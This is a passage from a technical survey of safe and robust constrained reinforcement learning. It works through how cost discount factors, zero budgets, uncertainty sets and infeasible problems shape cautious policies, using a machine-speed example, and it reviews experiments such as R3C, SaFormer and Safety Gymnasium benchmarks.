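When the reward and the constraint use the same discount factor, the constraint's weight relative to the reward stays constant over time. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier η, the problem then reduces to adding η to every reward. Adding a constant to every reward has no effect on the choice of policy if runs never end, but here they can end, so the constant favors policies that survive longer. A designer who writes the reward as 1 minus effort, instead of minus effort, has therefore already made the policy more cautious, perhaps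 without noticing.

Suppose that fast running only wears the machine, and the designer gives each fast step a continuation probability of 0.99. At γ = 0.95, a machine that always runs fast survives with probability 0.832. Requiring 0.9 allows it to run fast a constant 55 per cent of the time, as the budget of 0.1 did. The optimal policy switches from always fast to always slow at η = 3.95, which is a penalty of 79 per lost run. The earlier penalty was 81. It is lower here because a run that stops now also loses the reward of its last step. As before, no fixed multiplier makes the mixture of fast and slow running the only optimal policy.

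A survival constraint generally can't replace a budget on expected cost, because once a run's survival probability is near zero, further violations barely reduce it. Suppose the probability of surviving a step with cost c is α = exp(−kc), so larger violations shorten the expected horizon more. The overall survival probability is then the average of exp(−kG), where G is the total cost when the run ends, while an ordinary budget limits the average of G itself. With k = 1, a policy that incurs a total cost of 1 on 10 per cent of runs and no cost on the rest has a survival probability of 0.937 and an expected cost of 0.1. A policy that incurs a total cost of 1,000 on 6.3 per cent of runs and none on the rest has the same survival probability but an expected cost of 63.

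When G has an exponential distribution, the two constraints agree, and a budget of d is equivalent to a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + kd). The formula is also close for steady wear. If the machine wears by 0.01 at every step and k = 10, the formula gives 0.333, and the true survival probability is 0.322. Milosevic and colleagues propose measuring how total cost is distributed across runs before choosing between the two constraints. On the Safety Gymnasium benchmark, that measurement predicted which tasks would have a good trade-off between reward and violations under survival weighting, and which needed a cumulative budget.

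The main application is a simulated humanoid with 90 muscles, where exceeding limits on joint torque, muscle use and ground forces indicates a deteriorating gait. Good steps should not offset a bad one, so a budget describes the aim poorly. One of the two algorithms matched the most realistic gait of a specialised method, and reached its own most realistic gait after 21 million training steps, compared with 90 million for the specialised method. Because the reward was 1 minus effort, the policy had an incentive to survive from the start and no multiplier needed tuning. The method gives no guarantee about any single action, and it cannot enforce an exact budget on each run because it does not record past costs.

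## What the extreme cases show

With a moderate cost budget or uncertainty set, small changes in risk lead to small changes in the policy. For example, a slightly higher failure probability means slightly fewer fast steps. At the extremes, the questions become yes-or-no. With a budget of zero, any chance of failure rules a policy out, however small that chance is. If the uncertainty set is too large, no policy is feasible, and the designer has to relax a requirement.

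### A budget of zero

Suppose that costs are never negative and that γ_c is above zero. A budget of zero requires

E[c₀] + γ_c E[c₁] + γ_c² E[c₂] + … ≤ 0.

If costs cannot be negative and their average is zero, every cost must be zero with probability one. A feasible policy therefore incurs no cost at any step of any run, so the limit on the average is also a limit on every run. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) uses this argument to treat strict safety as an ordinary constrained MDP.

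Unless failure is impossible, the machine operator must always run slow, which earns 20 instead of the 40 from running fast. Even a tiny budget can change this. If fast steps fail once in a billion times, a budget of one in a hundred million allows the operator to always run fast at γ_c = 0.9.

The discount factor also stops mattering, since every value of γ_c above zero leaves the same feasible policies. This holds only if the discounted cost must be exactly zero. Running slow for 100 steps and then fast forever has a discounted cost of about 0.000002 at γ_c = 0.9. Software that rounds this cost to zero would accept the policy, even though it is certain to break the machine.

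Whether a policy meets a zero budget depends only on which transitions are possible, as with any requirement on every run. A zero budget under the nominal model is therefore the same constraint as a zero budget under the worst model with the same possible transitions. The reward still depends on the nominal probabilities, so the matching robust problem is the one that Mankowitz and colleagues call RC. At a positive budget, the two constraints differ. With a budget of 0.1 and γ_c = 0.9, the nominal constraint lets the operator always run fast, while an operator who must meet the budget for every failure probability below 1 can run fast at only 1.1 per cent of steps.

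Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, extend the result to other budgets. In their model each transition either does one unit of damage or none, and no run may suffer more than Δ units in total. The smallest allowance k(s, a) that makes action a safe in state s satisfies

k(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ damage on the way to s′ + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

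This is a robust Bellman equation that takes the worst case over all possible next states, so the probabilities do not appear in it. If a failed machine could be repaired at once and five failures were allowed per run, the operator would run it fast until the fifth failure, after 500 steps on average, and slowly from then on. The probabilities therefore drop out because the limit must hold on every run. Zero is special because limiting the average number of failures to zero also requires every run to have none.

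Castellano and colleagues use a small problem with two actions to compare a damage limit on every run with a limit on the average across runs. One action earns a reward and does one unit of damage, and the other ends the run. If every run is limited to five units, the best policy does exactly five units of damage each time. If only the average is limited to five, the best stationary policy takes the damaging action with probability 5/6, and a third of runs exceed five units.

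### The transition nobody has seen

To apply a zero budget, a designer needs to know which transitions can happen, and one observation of each is enough. Castellano and colleagues show that

(1/μ) log(2|S|²|A|/δ)

samples of each state and action reveal every possible transition with probability at least 1 − δ, where μ is the probability of the rarest one. For the machine, with two states, two actions, μ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, this is 577 samples. Under the data rule of Russel and colleagues, the operator needed about 29,000 fast steps just to bring the allowance for p down to 0.02. The number of samples also does not depend on the discount factor, whereas the standard number for learning a nearly optimal policy grows as 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 125 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.95.

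The weak point is μ, which the designer must know or guess beforehand. Suppose a slow step fails with probability 0.002. In 577 slow steps, the operator has a 32 per cent chance of seeing no failure. An operator who sees none treats failure on a slow step as impossible and runs slow for ever, and the machine eventually breaks.

Learning a policy that meets a cost limit of zero is also hard in practice. Wagner and colleagues argue that where any cost means catastrophe, the limit should be zero, and a positive limit such as the 25 common on the Safety Gymnasium benchmark is a tuning parameter. They tested their own algorithm and ten others at a limit of zero on seven of the benchmark's tasks. Their algorithm completed at least 98 per cent of runs without a violation on three tasks, but only 66 to 79 per cent on the four harder ones, where a robot pushes a box or reaches goals among hazards.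 No algorithm exceeded 93 per cent on any of those four, and the one that reached 93 per cent ended with a negative reward.

They attribute part of the shortfall to noisy gradient estimates and to costs that occur too rarely to learn from easily. Methods that adjust a Lagrange multiplier have another problem when the cost limit is zero. The measured cost can never fall below the limit, so the multiplier can never decrease. For the machine, any multiplier above 81 gives the right policy, but in a harder problem a multiplier that starts too low allows violations for a long time, and one that starts too high stays too high.

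### Reaching a safe place

Discounting also leaves unchanged the answer to another yes-or-no question, whether a policy safely returns the system to its region of proven safety. Yun and colleagues train a backup policy to do this by giving a score of 1 for the first safe arrival, discounted by a factor γ for each step taken, and zero for a run that becomes unsafe first. If the dynamics are deterministic, a policy that arrives safely after N steps scores γ^N, which is positive, and a policy that never does scores zero.

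A state's best possible score is positive exactly when some policy can get from there to the region safely, because γ^N is positive for every finite N. Yun and colleagues prove that this set of states is the same for every γ between 0 and 1. From 20 steps away, the best score is 0.82 at γ = 0.99 and 0.000001 at γ = 0.5, both positive. Discounting therefore has no drawback in principle, and it makes the Bellman update converge and favors the quickest safe route. In practice, a learned value function would probably not distinguish 0.000001 from zero, so a γ close to 1 is still the sensible choice.

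The proof does not extend to random dynamics, where a positive score shows only that safe arrival is possible. The score is then the probability of arriving safely before a random stopping time, so both delay and danger lower it. At γ = 0.9, a score of 0.35 could mean certain safe arrival in ten steps, or a 39 per cent chance of safe arrival in one step and disaster otherwise.

### A discount factor of zero or one

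At γ_c = 0, the constraint covers only the first step. A fast step has an expected cost of 0.01, so a budget of 0.1 lets the operator run fast forever. Even a budget of zero requires only the first step to be slow, so the zero-budget argument needs γ_c > 0.

A designer could fix this by applying the constraint at every step, which turns it into a limit on the expected cost of each step. But such a limit doesn't account for later costs. The car that needs 40 metres to stop would meet a limit of zero until it was one step from the obstacle, when no action could meet it. With any γ_c above zero, a zero budget keeps the car out of that position.

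At γ_c = 1, every failure counts in full, no matter when it happens. Because the machine can fail only once, the budget then works the same way as the joint chance constraint, and a limit of 0.1 allows ten fast steps over the machine's whole lifetime. The small unused part of the budget allows an eleventh with a probability of 48 per cent. Reward is still discounted, so it is best to take the fast steps at the start.

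| γ_c | Budget | Best policy | Reward | Chance of ever failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | Always fast | 33.6 | 100% |
| 0 | 0 | Slow once, then always fast | 32.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.1 | Fast for 10 or 11 steps, then always slow | 26.5 | 10% |
| Any value above 0 | 0 | Always slow | 20.0 | 0% |

The budget is easiest to interpret with a factor of 1, where a limit of 0.1 means a one-in-ten chance of ever breaking the machine. Intermediate values limit the chance of failure before a clock stops. A factor of 1 is also very restrictive. Any constant share of fast steps, however small, eventually leads to certain failure, so the only feasible stationary policy is to run slow for ever, which gives up 6.5 of the 26.5. Even if the machine could be repaired, the limit would still be ten fast steps in total, because a steady rate of harm adds up to infinity. The one-in-ten figure also depends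 on the model being accurate. If p is really 0.02, ten fast steps carry an 18 per cent chance of failure.

### Too much uncertainty

Uncertainty has its own extreme. Suppose that contamination lets nature replace 1 per cent of transitions, and so make the machine fail at any speed. The worst-case cost of always running slow is then

0.01/(1 − 0.99 γ_c),

which is 0.092 at γ_c = 0.9 and 0.50 at γ_c = 0.99. No policy has a lower worst-case cost, because running fast only adds risk. With a budget of 0.1, the operator who uses γ_c = 0.9 can still run fast at 10 per cent of steps. The operator who uses 0.99 has no feasible policy.

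The problem becomes infeasible at γ_c = 0.909, an average clock of only 11 steps. To keep a factor of 0.99, the designer could allow for contamination of at most 0.11 per cent. With a budget of zero, any contamination, even one in a billion, leaves no feasible policy because it makes failure possible under every action.

More contamination also blurs the difference between careful and careless policies, as the worst-case costs at γ_c = 0.9 show.

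| Contamination | Always slow | Always fast | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| 1% | 0.092 | 0.169 | 0.077 |
| 10% | 0.526 | 0.550 | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.909 | 0.911 | 0.002 |
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With total contamination, the machine fails at the first step whatever the operator does. Every policy has a worst-case cost of 1, so the constraint doesn't help choose between them. Running slowly gives no protection, and the operator keeps the reward of the step on which the machine fails. That reward is 2 for a fast step and 1 for a slow one, so the robust choice is to run fast.

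### How a modest set becomes an enormous one

A designer can end up with something close to total contamination by accident. Robust problems are much easier to solve when the uncertainty set is rectangular, so a designer may be tempted to enlarge a set until it is. Hansen and Sargent (2022) warn in *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* that, under a limit on relative entropy, this enlargement can produce a "degenerate decision problem".

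Suppose that the machine starts hot on 4 per cent of days, that a fast step on a hot day fails with probability 0.01, and that the set contains every model whose total relative entropy from these probabilities is at most 0.05. The set then includes a model in which only one day in a thousand is hot but fast steps on hot days always fail. Its relative entropy is 0.041, because a large distortion adds little if it almost never applies. The set also includes a model in which 11.5 per cent of days are hot and the failure probability is unchanged. The rectangular set must contain every combination of these parts, including a model in which 11.5 per cent of days are hot and fast steps on those days always fail. The worst-case probability of a hot day with a failure therefore rises from 0.018 in the original set to 0.115 in the rectangular one.

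In this two-stage setting, an entropy limit of ε places no restriction on what follows an event whose nominal probability is below 1 − exp(−ε), which is 0.049 for ε = 0.05. In continuous time, the limit has no effect. A large distortion can use arbitrarily little entropy if it is brief enough, and the enlarged set can combine such distortions in sequence. Hansen and Sargent prove that, however small the original limit, the enlarged set contains every model in their class that gives zero probability to every finite-time event that has zero probability under the baseline model.

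That is close to the set of models that a zero budget guards against, and it makes a policy similarly cautious. It can also make the policy plainly bad, because another policy may do at least as well under every model the designer originally had in mind, and better under some. Hansen and Sargent prefer to keep the smaller set and penalize entropy. They also recommend a check that the statistician Irving Good proposed in 1952, which is to look at the worst-case model and ask whether it is believable. This check takes little work and would expose the machine that fails on every hot day.

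### When no policy is feasible

A designer can check whether a problem is feasible before considering reward, by computing the lowest cost that any policy can achieve from each state. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) defines the safe set for a given budget as the states where this lowest discounted cost is within the budget. For the machine with 1 per cent contamination, the lowest worst-case cost at γ_c = 0.99 is 0.50, so no policy can meet a budget of 0.1 in the worst case.

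The obvious change is to relax the budget. *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Huan and Ribeiro, 2023) gives a systematic way to do this for ordinary constrained MDPs. The designer sets a penalty that grows with the relaxation, and the algorithm relaxes the budget until a further small increase would raise the penalty as much as the reward. The theory applies to the contaminated machine because the same model is worst for both reward and cost. With both discount factors at 0.95, the lowest worst-case cost is 0.168, and each unit of budget above that adds 101 to the worst-case reward until the operator always runs fast.

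If the charge is 500 times the square of the relaxation, the budget settles at 0.20. The operator always runs fast if the multiplier is 250 instead, and always runs slow if it is 750. Ding and colleagues thus replace the choice of a budget with the choice of a charge. That choice may be just as hard to justify, but their method does ensure that the problem is feasible. Relaxing the budget also weakens the guarantee on failures, since at a budget of 0.20, one run in five may fail before time runs out.

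Relaxing the constraint sometimes adds little reward. When Wagner and colleagues raised the limit from 0 to 15 for the existing algorithms, the algorithms became much less safe on the easier tasks without gaining much more reward. On the harder tasks, they gained modestly more reward but were clearly less safe. Lowering γ_c also relaxes the constraint, though less visibly. At γ_c = 0.9 the contaminated machine has a feasible policy again, but even if it always runs slow, its worst-case chance of failing within 100 steps is still 63 per cent.

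Another response is to keep the budget as a target and minimise the violation, which for the contaminated machine means always running slow. The danger is that reward no longer affects the choice. If the operator could also pause the machine, and nature could break a paused machine just as easily, pausing and running slow would have the same worst-case cost, and an algorithm that minimised only cost might pause for ever. Using reward to break ties prevents this only when the costs are exactly equal. If pausing failed with probability 0.0099 instead of 0.01, it would have the lower worst-case cost, and the operator would give up all reward to lower the cost from 0.503 to 0.500.

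Wagner and colleagues show that a similar loss can occur during training even when a perfectly safe policy exists. In their example, the first action decides whether to enter a second state, where one action earns a reward safely and another incurs a cost. The best policy enters and takes the safe action. Constrained policy optimisation, a widely used algorithm, switches to reducing cost alone whenever it cannot meet the limit, and it can do so quickly by entering less often. If its initial policy enters half the time, it never earns more than half of the best reward. At each update, Wagner and colleagues' own algorithm requires only a fixed fraction of the largest possible cost reduction. On finite problems, its idealised form converges to the lowest achievable cost, even if that is above zero, and the highest reward among policies with that cost.

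A designer can also shrink the uncertainty set. The earlier car, travelling at 20 metres per second and 30 metres from an obstacle, can brake at 8 metres per second squared on a dry road and stop in 25 metres. On a wet road, it can brake at only 5 metres per second squared and cannot stop in time. An adversary that picks the worst road always picks the wet one, where every policy fails, so a learner trained against it never practises on the dry road, where braking would work. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this problem for a cruise-control system with uncertain braking and speed. Its method searches for the largest set of conditions that some policy can survive and learns a policy that is safe in all of them.

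The policy has no guarantee in the conditions left out of the smaller set. On the wet road, full braking would still halve the impact speed to 10 metres per second, but a constraint that counts only whether the car crashes does not reflect this reduction, so it helps to combine the smaller set with an instruction to limit the damage outside it. Shrinking the set is easiest to defend when data support it. About 2,700 slow steps without a failure would let the machine operator rule out a slow failure probability above 0.11 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and at that probability always running slow meets the budget of 0.1 at γ_c = 0.99. Cutting the allowance to 0.11 per cent without the data would make the problem mathematically feasible without making the machine any safer.

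The last resort is to stop, or not to start. This gives up the whole reward, which is 20 for the slow machine, and the work the machine was meant to do. Pausing does not help if a paused machine can fail, so the operator has to decline the run before it begins. It is too late to do that when the car is already 30 metres from the obstacle on a wet road.

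## What experiments show when the environment changes

Researchers train a policy in a simulator under a cost limit, then alter the simulator and measure cost and reward again. Policies trained without regard to model error often exceed the cost limit after the change. Robust training reduces these violations, sometimes with no loss of reward in the altered environment. But the tests are small, and many alter the same quantity that the robust learner trained on.

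### Altered bodies and joints

In 2020, Mankowitz and colleagues ran early tests of whether a learner still satisfies its constraints when the dynamics change, and they knew of no earlier work on the question. They first trained an ordinary constrained learner on ten simulated control tasks. It satisfied its constraints in the environment where it trained, but as they altered the dynamics further, its return fell and its cost rose above the limit.

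Their main comparison used six tasks. In three, a cart had to swing up a pole, and the researchers altered the pole's mass or the damping of the cart or joint. In the other three, they altered the thigh or torso length of a two-legged walker or the shin length of a four-legged robot. Each robust learner trained on an uncertainty set of three versions of its task: the nominal one and two altered ones. The researchers then tested it on nine or ten further versions and averaged the results over five training runs. The highest possible return was 1,000. Overshoot is how far the average cost per step exceeded the limit, or zero if the policy stayed within it.

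| What the training made robust | Return (D4PG) | Overshoot (D4PG) | Return (DMPO) | Overshoot (DMPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| Reward only | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| Constraint only (RC) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| Reward and constraint (R3C) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

With both D4PG and DMPO, two standard learning algorithms, making the constraint robust cut the overshoot of the cost limit by more than a third, while making only the reward robust hardly changed it. A policy trained to keep its reward in altered versions of the task still broke its cost limit in them, which supports the view that a cost limit and robustness guard against different errors.

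Robustness did not reduce the reward in the altered environments. R3C earned 9 per cent more than the non-robust learner with D4PG and 26 per cent more with DMPO. The D4PG result is weak, because the gain of 61 is smaller than the reported spread of either average (±93 and ±78). The averages also leave out the nominal environment, where theory predicts that robustness lowers reward. On the walker with altered thighs, the learners with robust constraints stayed far below the constraint limit in both the nominal and altered environments. Mankowitz and colleagues saw this as a sign that robust training may be too cautious.

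The robust policies still broke their limits on average, with a mean overshoot of 0.10. That is large, since the six limits range from 0.1 to 0.7 and average about 0.21. One likely reason is that 39 of the 55 test settings lay outside the range of the training set. For example, the walker's torso was between 0.30 and 0.34 long in training but between 0.42 and 0.57 in the tests. Failures outside the training range do not contradict the theory, but they show that robust policies can break their limits when a designer makes the uncertainty set too small.

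### Tests on small problems

In *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch*, Sun, He and colleagues (2024) compared their own robust method with four others on three problems small enough to solve with tables: a gambler betting on repeated coin tosses, a chain of states, and a walk across a slippery frozen lake. Each method had to keep a second score above a minimum, and each had five runs.

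Only Sun and colleagues' method met the floor in the gambler and frozen-lake problems. Of the four that missed it, two ignored model error and one maximised worst-case reward with no constraint. The fourth, R3C, computed worst-case values, but that was not enough to meet the floor. Sun and colleagues argue that R3C then improves the policy as if the worst model were fixed, although that model changes with the policy. All five methods met the floor in the chain problem, so it did not distinguish them on safety.

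In the gambler problem, the constrained robust method earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained robust one. Another experiment used a simulated robot that gathers objects, with random noise added to its environment. There the constrained robust method met its constraint and earned much more reward than three non-robust methods. The constraint results omit one of those three because it broke the limit so badly.

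In 2025, *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization* compared a robust method with the non-robust method it adapts. The tests used a gridworld and the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley. The robust method was safe under model uncertainty, while the non-robust one could break its constraints in the worst case. The comparison is cleaner than most because the two methods share much of their design, but robustness is not the only difference, since the robust method also keeps a running target for the reward.

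A worst-case score favours a method trained against the same uncertainty set, because its training optimised that score. Such a test can show that ignoring model error may lead a policy to violate a constraint, but it doesn't estimate how often this would happen under realistic changes to the environment.

### Peak cost under altered gravity

In 2026, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested limits on peak cost while varying gravity at random. Their first task was to balance a pole on a cart that should stay within 1 unit of the centre. Each step outside that region incurred a cost equal to the cart's distance from the centre, and a run that ended before step 450 incurred a cost of 10. The limit on peak cost was 2. The robust learner trained with random changes in gravity with a standard deviation of 0.5, which the tests raised to 2.0.

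| Training | Peak cost under altered gravity |
|---|---|
| Surrogate objective, robust, with altered gravity | Zero |
| Surrogate objective, normal gravity | Below the limit |
| Priced constraint, normal gravity | Above the limit |

Much of the apparent advantage of robust training may come from the training objective. The Lagrangian method, which adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, had already exceeded the limit while training under normal gravity. The surrogate method, which minimises the larger of two quantities, stayed within the limit in the tests without having trained on altered gravity. Training the Lagrangian method under altered gravity as well would have helped to separate the effect of the objective from that of robust training.

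The limit was also looser than the safety region. A cart 1.9 units from the centre has a cost of 1.9, which is within the limit even though the cart is well outside the region. The robust policy's peak cost was zero, so its cart never left the region.

The second task was HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The cost was the amount by which the largest joint torque exceeded 0.5, with a limit of 0.1. The tests were milder than the training, with a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 2.0. During training, all the methods were safe, and the robust learner earned a lower return than two of the three alternatives. In the tests, which altered gravity, it stayed within the limit and had the highest return.

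The robust learner's lower return during training may not be due to robustness alone, because it also trained in a harder environment. The task is also a weak test of safety because the cost depends only on the policy's own actions. An engineer could satisfy the constraint under any gravity by capping every torque at 0.6.

### Changing the discount factor

Zhang and colleagues used a simulated racing car to test their claim that a smaller discount factor adds robustness. The car had to cover as much of the track as possible under separate constraints on slow driving and on driving near the edge. They trained policies with discount factors of 0.95, 0.925 and 0.90. They then changed the car's power, inertia, braking or steering angle and used a discount factor of 0.95 to evaluate every policy.

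Policies trained with the smaller factors met more of the constraints after these changes, and they also earned more reward after some changes to the steering. The theory behind the method assumes contamination, but the protection extended to these other kinds of change.

This experiment changed the reward's discount factor along with the constraint's, so it does not isolate the effect of the constraint's factor. The constraints set a minimum on a second score, so the result does not carry over to constraints that set a maximum on cost. The published results are averages over three training runs, smoothed across neighbouring test settings, and an average can satisfy a constraint even when one run violates it.

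*SaFormer* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) directly compared limits on discounted and undiscounted cost. The methods learned only from recorded runs of HalfCheetah, and the dynamics did not change. The cost was the total torque applied. The limit was 400 when the cost discount factor γ_c was 0.99. Without discounting (γ_c = 1), it was 4,490 for the medium dataset and 4,300 for the other two.

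The table shows how far each method's cost was above or below the limit. BCQ-L and CPQ are earlier methods, and SaFormer is the new one. The third column shows how far the limit was below an unconstrained policy's cost.

| Data | γ_c | Reduction needed | BCQ-L | CPQ | SaFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.99 | 9.5% | +5.4% | +0.2% | −0.3% |
| Medium, replay | 0.99 | 8.3% | +4.5% | +2.4% | −0.6% |
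| Medium, expert | 0.99 | 6.9% | +6.3% | −1.5% | −1.2% |
| Medium | 1 | 0.9% | +0.9% | +1.3% | −0.1% |
| Medium, replay | 1 | 3.3% | +3.3% | +2.5% | −0.2% |
| Medium, expert | 1 | 4.0% | +3.9% | +1.6% | −0.1% |

Both earlier methods, BCQ-L and CPQ, broke all three undiscounted limits. BCQ-L also broke all three discounted limits, and CPQ broke two, although the paper reports only one violation for CPQ, apparently overlooking an excess of 0.2 per cent.

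The undiscounted limits were also looser. A HalfCheetah run lasts 1,000 steps, and at γ_c = 0.99 the discount weights add up to about 100, so the discounted limit of 400 allows an average torque of about 4.0 per step, while the undiscounted limit of 4,300 allows 4.3. Without discounting, BCQ-L's cost was within 0.3 per cent of the unconstrained policy's on every data set, so the constraint had almost no effect on it. The paper attributes these failures to instability in Q-learning, which estimates the long-run value of each action from the estimated values of later ones. The experiment shows that an undiscounted limit can be harder to learn, but not how γ_c changes caution once a method has learned to obey the limit.

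SaFormer stayed within all six limits. On the medium data at γ_c = 0.99, its reward was 9 per cent lower than the unconstrained policy's, and on the replay data it was 22 per cent lower. On the expert data its reward was much higher, because unconstrained training had produced a poor policy.

### Training on one total and reporting another

Many studies define the constraint on a discounted cost but report an undiscounted one. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026), for example, constrains expected discounted cost, but its results on nine tasks from the Safety Gymnasium benchmark compare the average undiscounted cost per episode with a limit of 25.

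A policy's total cost and its discounted cost can differ greatly. If a policy spreads a cost of 25 evenly over 1,000 steps, its discounted cost at γ_c = 0.99 is 2.5. If it incurs the whole cost in the second half of the run, the discounted cost is below 0.2. A reported total of 25 is therefore weak evidence of whether the policy met a discounted limit, and a policy that met a discounted limit of 25 could have a much larger total.

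Some methods in that comparison exceeded the limit of 25 even when the dynamics did not change. On the task where a car must press buttons, constrained policy optimisation averaged 33.3 over five training runs, and a more recent variant averaged 34.8. An overshoot in an altered environment is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers also report the overshoot in the original one.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a way to calculate how far a discounted constraint can miss a limit on the probability of harm. Suppose the probability that a run of N steps becomes unsafe must be at most δ. The constraint assigns 1 − δ/N to each unsafe step and −δ/N to each safe step, and the expected total must not exceed zero. Without discounting, this keeps the expected number of unsafe steps, and therefore the probability of any unsafe step, at or below δ.

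With discounting, an unsafe last step counts for only γ_c^(N−1) of its full weight. The probability of becoming unsafe can then be as high as

δ × (1 − γ_c^N)/(N(1 − γ_c)γ_c^(N−1)).

For a run of 100 steps with δ = 0.1, the bound is 0.17 at γ_c = 0.99. At γ_c = 0.95 the formula gives more than 1, so the constraint guarantees nothing. For a run of 1,000 steps, γ_c = 0.99 gives no guarantee either, and γ_c must be 0.999 to bring the bound back to 0.17. These bounds are for the worst case, in which all the harm comes at the end of the run. A designer can restore the original guarantee by dividing the allowance δ/N by the factor that multiplies δ in the formula, which makes the policy more conservative.

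A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that varies the discount factor γ_c while adjusting the budget to keep its meaning fixed. Studies commonly use one discount factor for all signals. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), for example, uses a single factor, although it could accommodate a separate one for each signal.

The machine shows what such an experiment would involve. Suppose that the operator accepts a 10 per cent chance of failure within 100 steps. A policy with a constant share of fast steps can then run fast 10.5 per cent of the time. To select that same policy, the budget has to change with γ_c:

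| γ_c | Budget that allows 10.5% fast steps |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.010 |
| 0.95 | 0.021 |
| 0.99 | 0.095 |

With these adjusted budgets, any remaining difference between trained policies would come from how they spread risk over time or from how easily the algorithm learns.

### The limits of the test designs

Most of these experiments use three to five training runs per method. If all five runs produce a policy that stays within its limit, the probability that another run would produce one that exceeds it could still be as high as 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. With three runs, the figure is 63 per cent. Testing each policy over many episodes measures that policy more accurately but does not reduce this uncertainty about the training method.

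The results are also hard to combine because the studies constrain different quantities. Mankowitz and colleagues limit the average cost per step, Sun and colleagues set a minimum for a second score, and Mukhopadhyay and colleagues limit the largest single cost. A violation of 0.1 therefore means something different in each study.

Combining reward and violations into one score does not solve the problem, because someone has to choose how much weight to give violations. Mankowitz and colleagues subtract 1,000 times the overshoot from the return. With this weight, the D4PG learner with only a robust constraint scores 579, and the one with only a robust reward scores 542. A weight below about 390 would reverse their order. R3C ranks first at any weight because it had the highest return and the lowest overshoot.

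The choice of perturbation matters at least as much. A learner trained on altered gravity has an advantage when the test also alters gravity. Broader tests exist for robust learning in general. *RobustRLlib* (2026) uses 44 configurations based on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The changes include friction between 0.38 and 1.06 times its normal value, limbs up to 19 per cent lighter or 17 per cent heavier, noisy motors, delayed actions and pushes to the torso. Testing whether cost limits hold across a similar range would show whether protection against one kind of change carries over to others.

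Moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot changes the environment in ways the researchers did not design. As and colleagues trained policies entirely in simulation, using their penalty for uncertain predictions, and then ran them on two robots. The policies satisfied their constraints without further training and did substantially better than the alternatives on both safety and performance. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a test in another altered simulator would be, but it covers only two robots and the particular ways each differed from its simulator.
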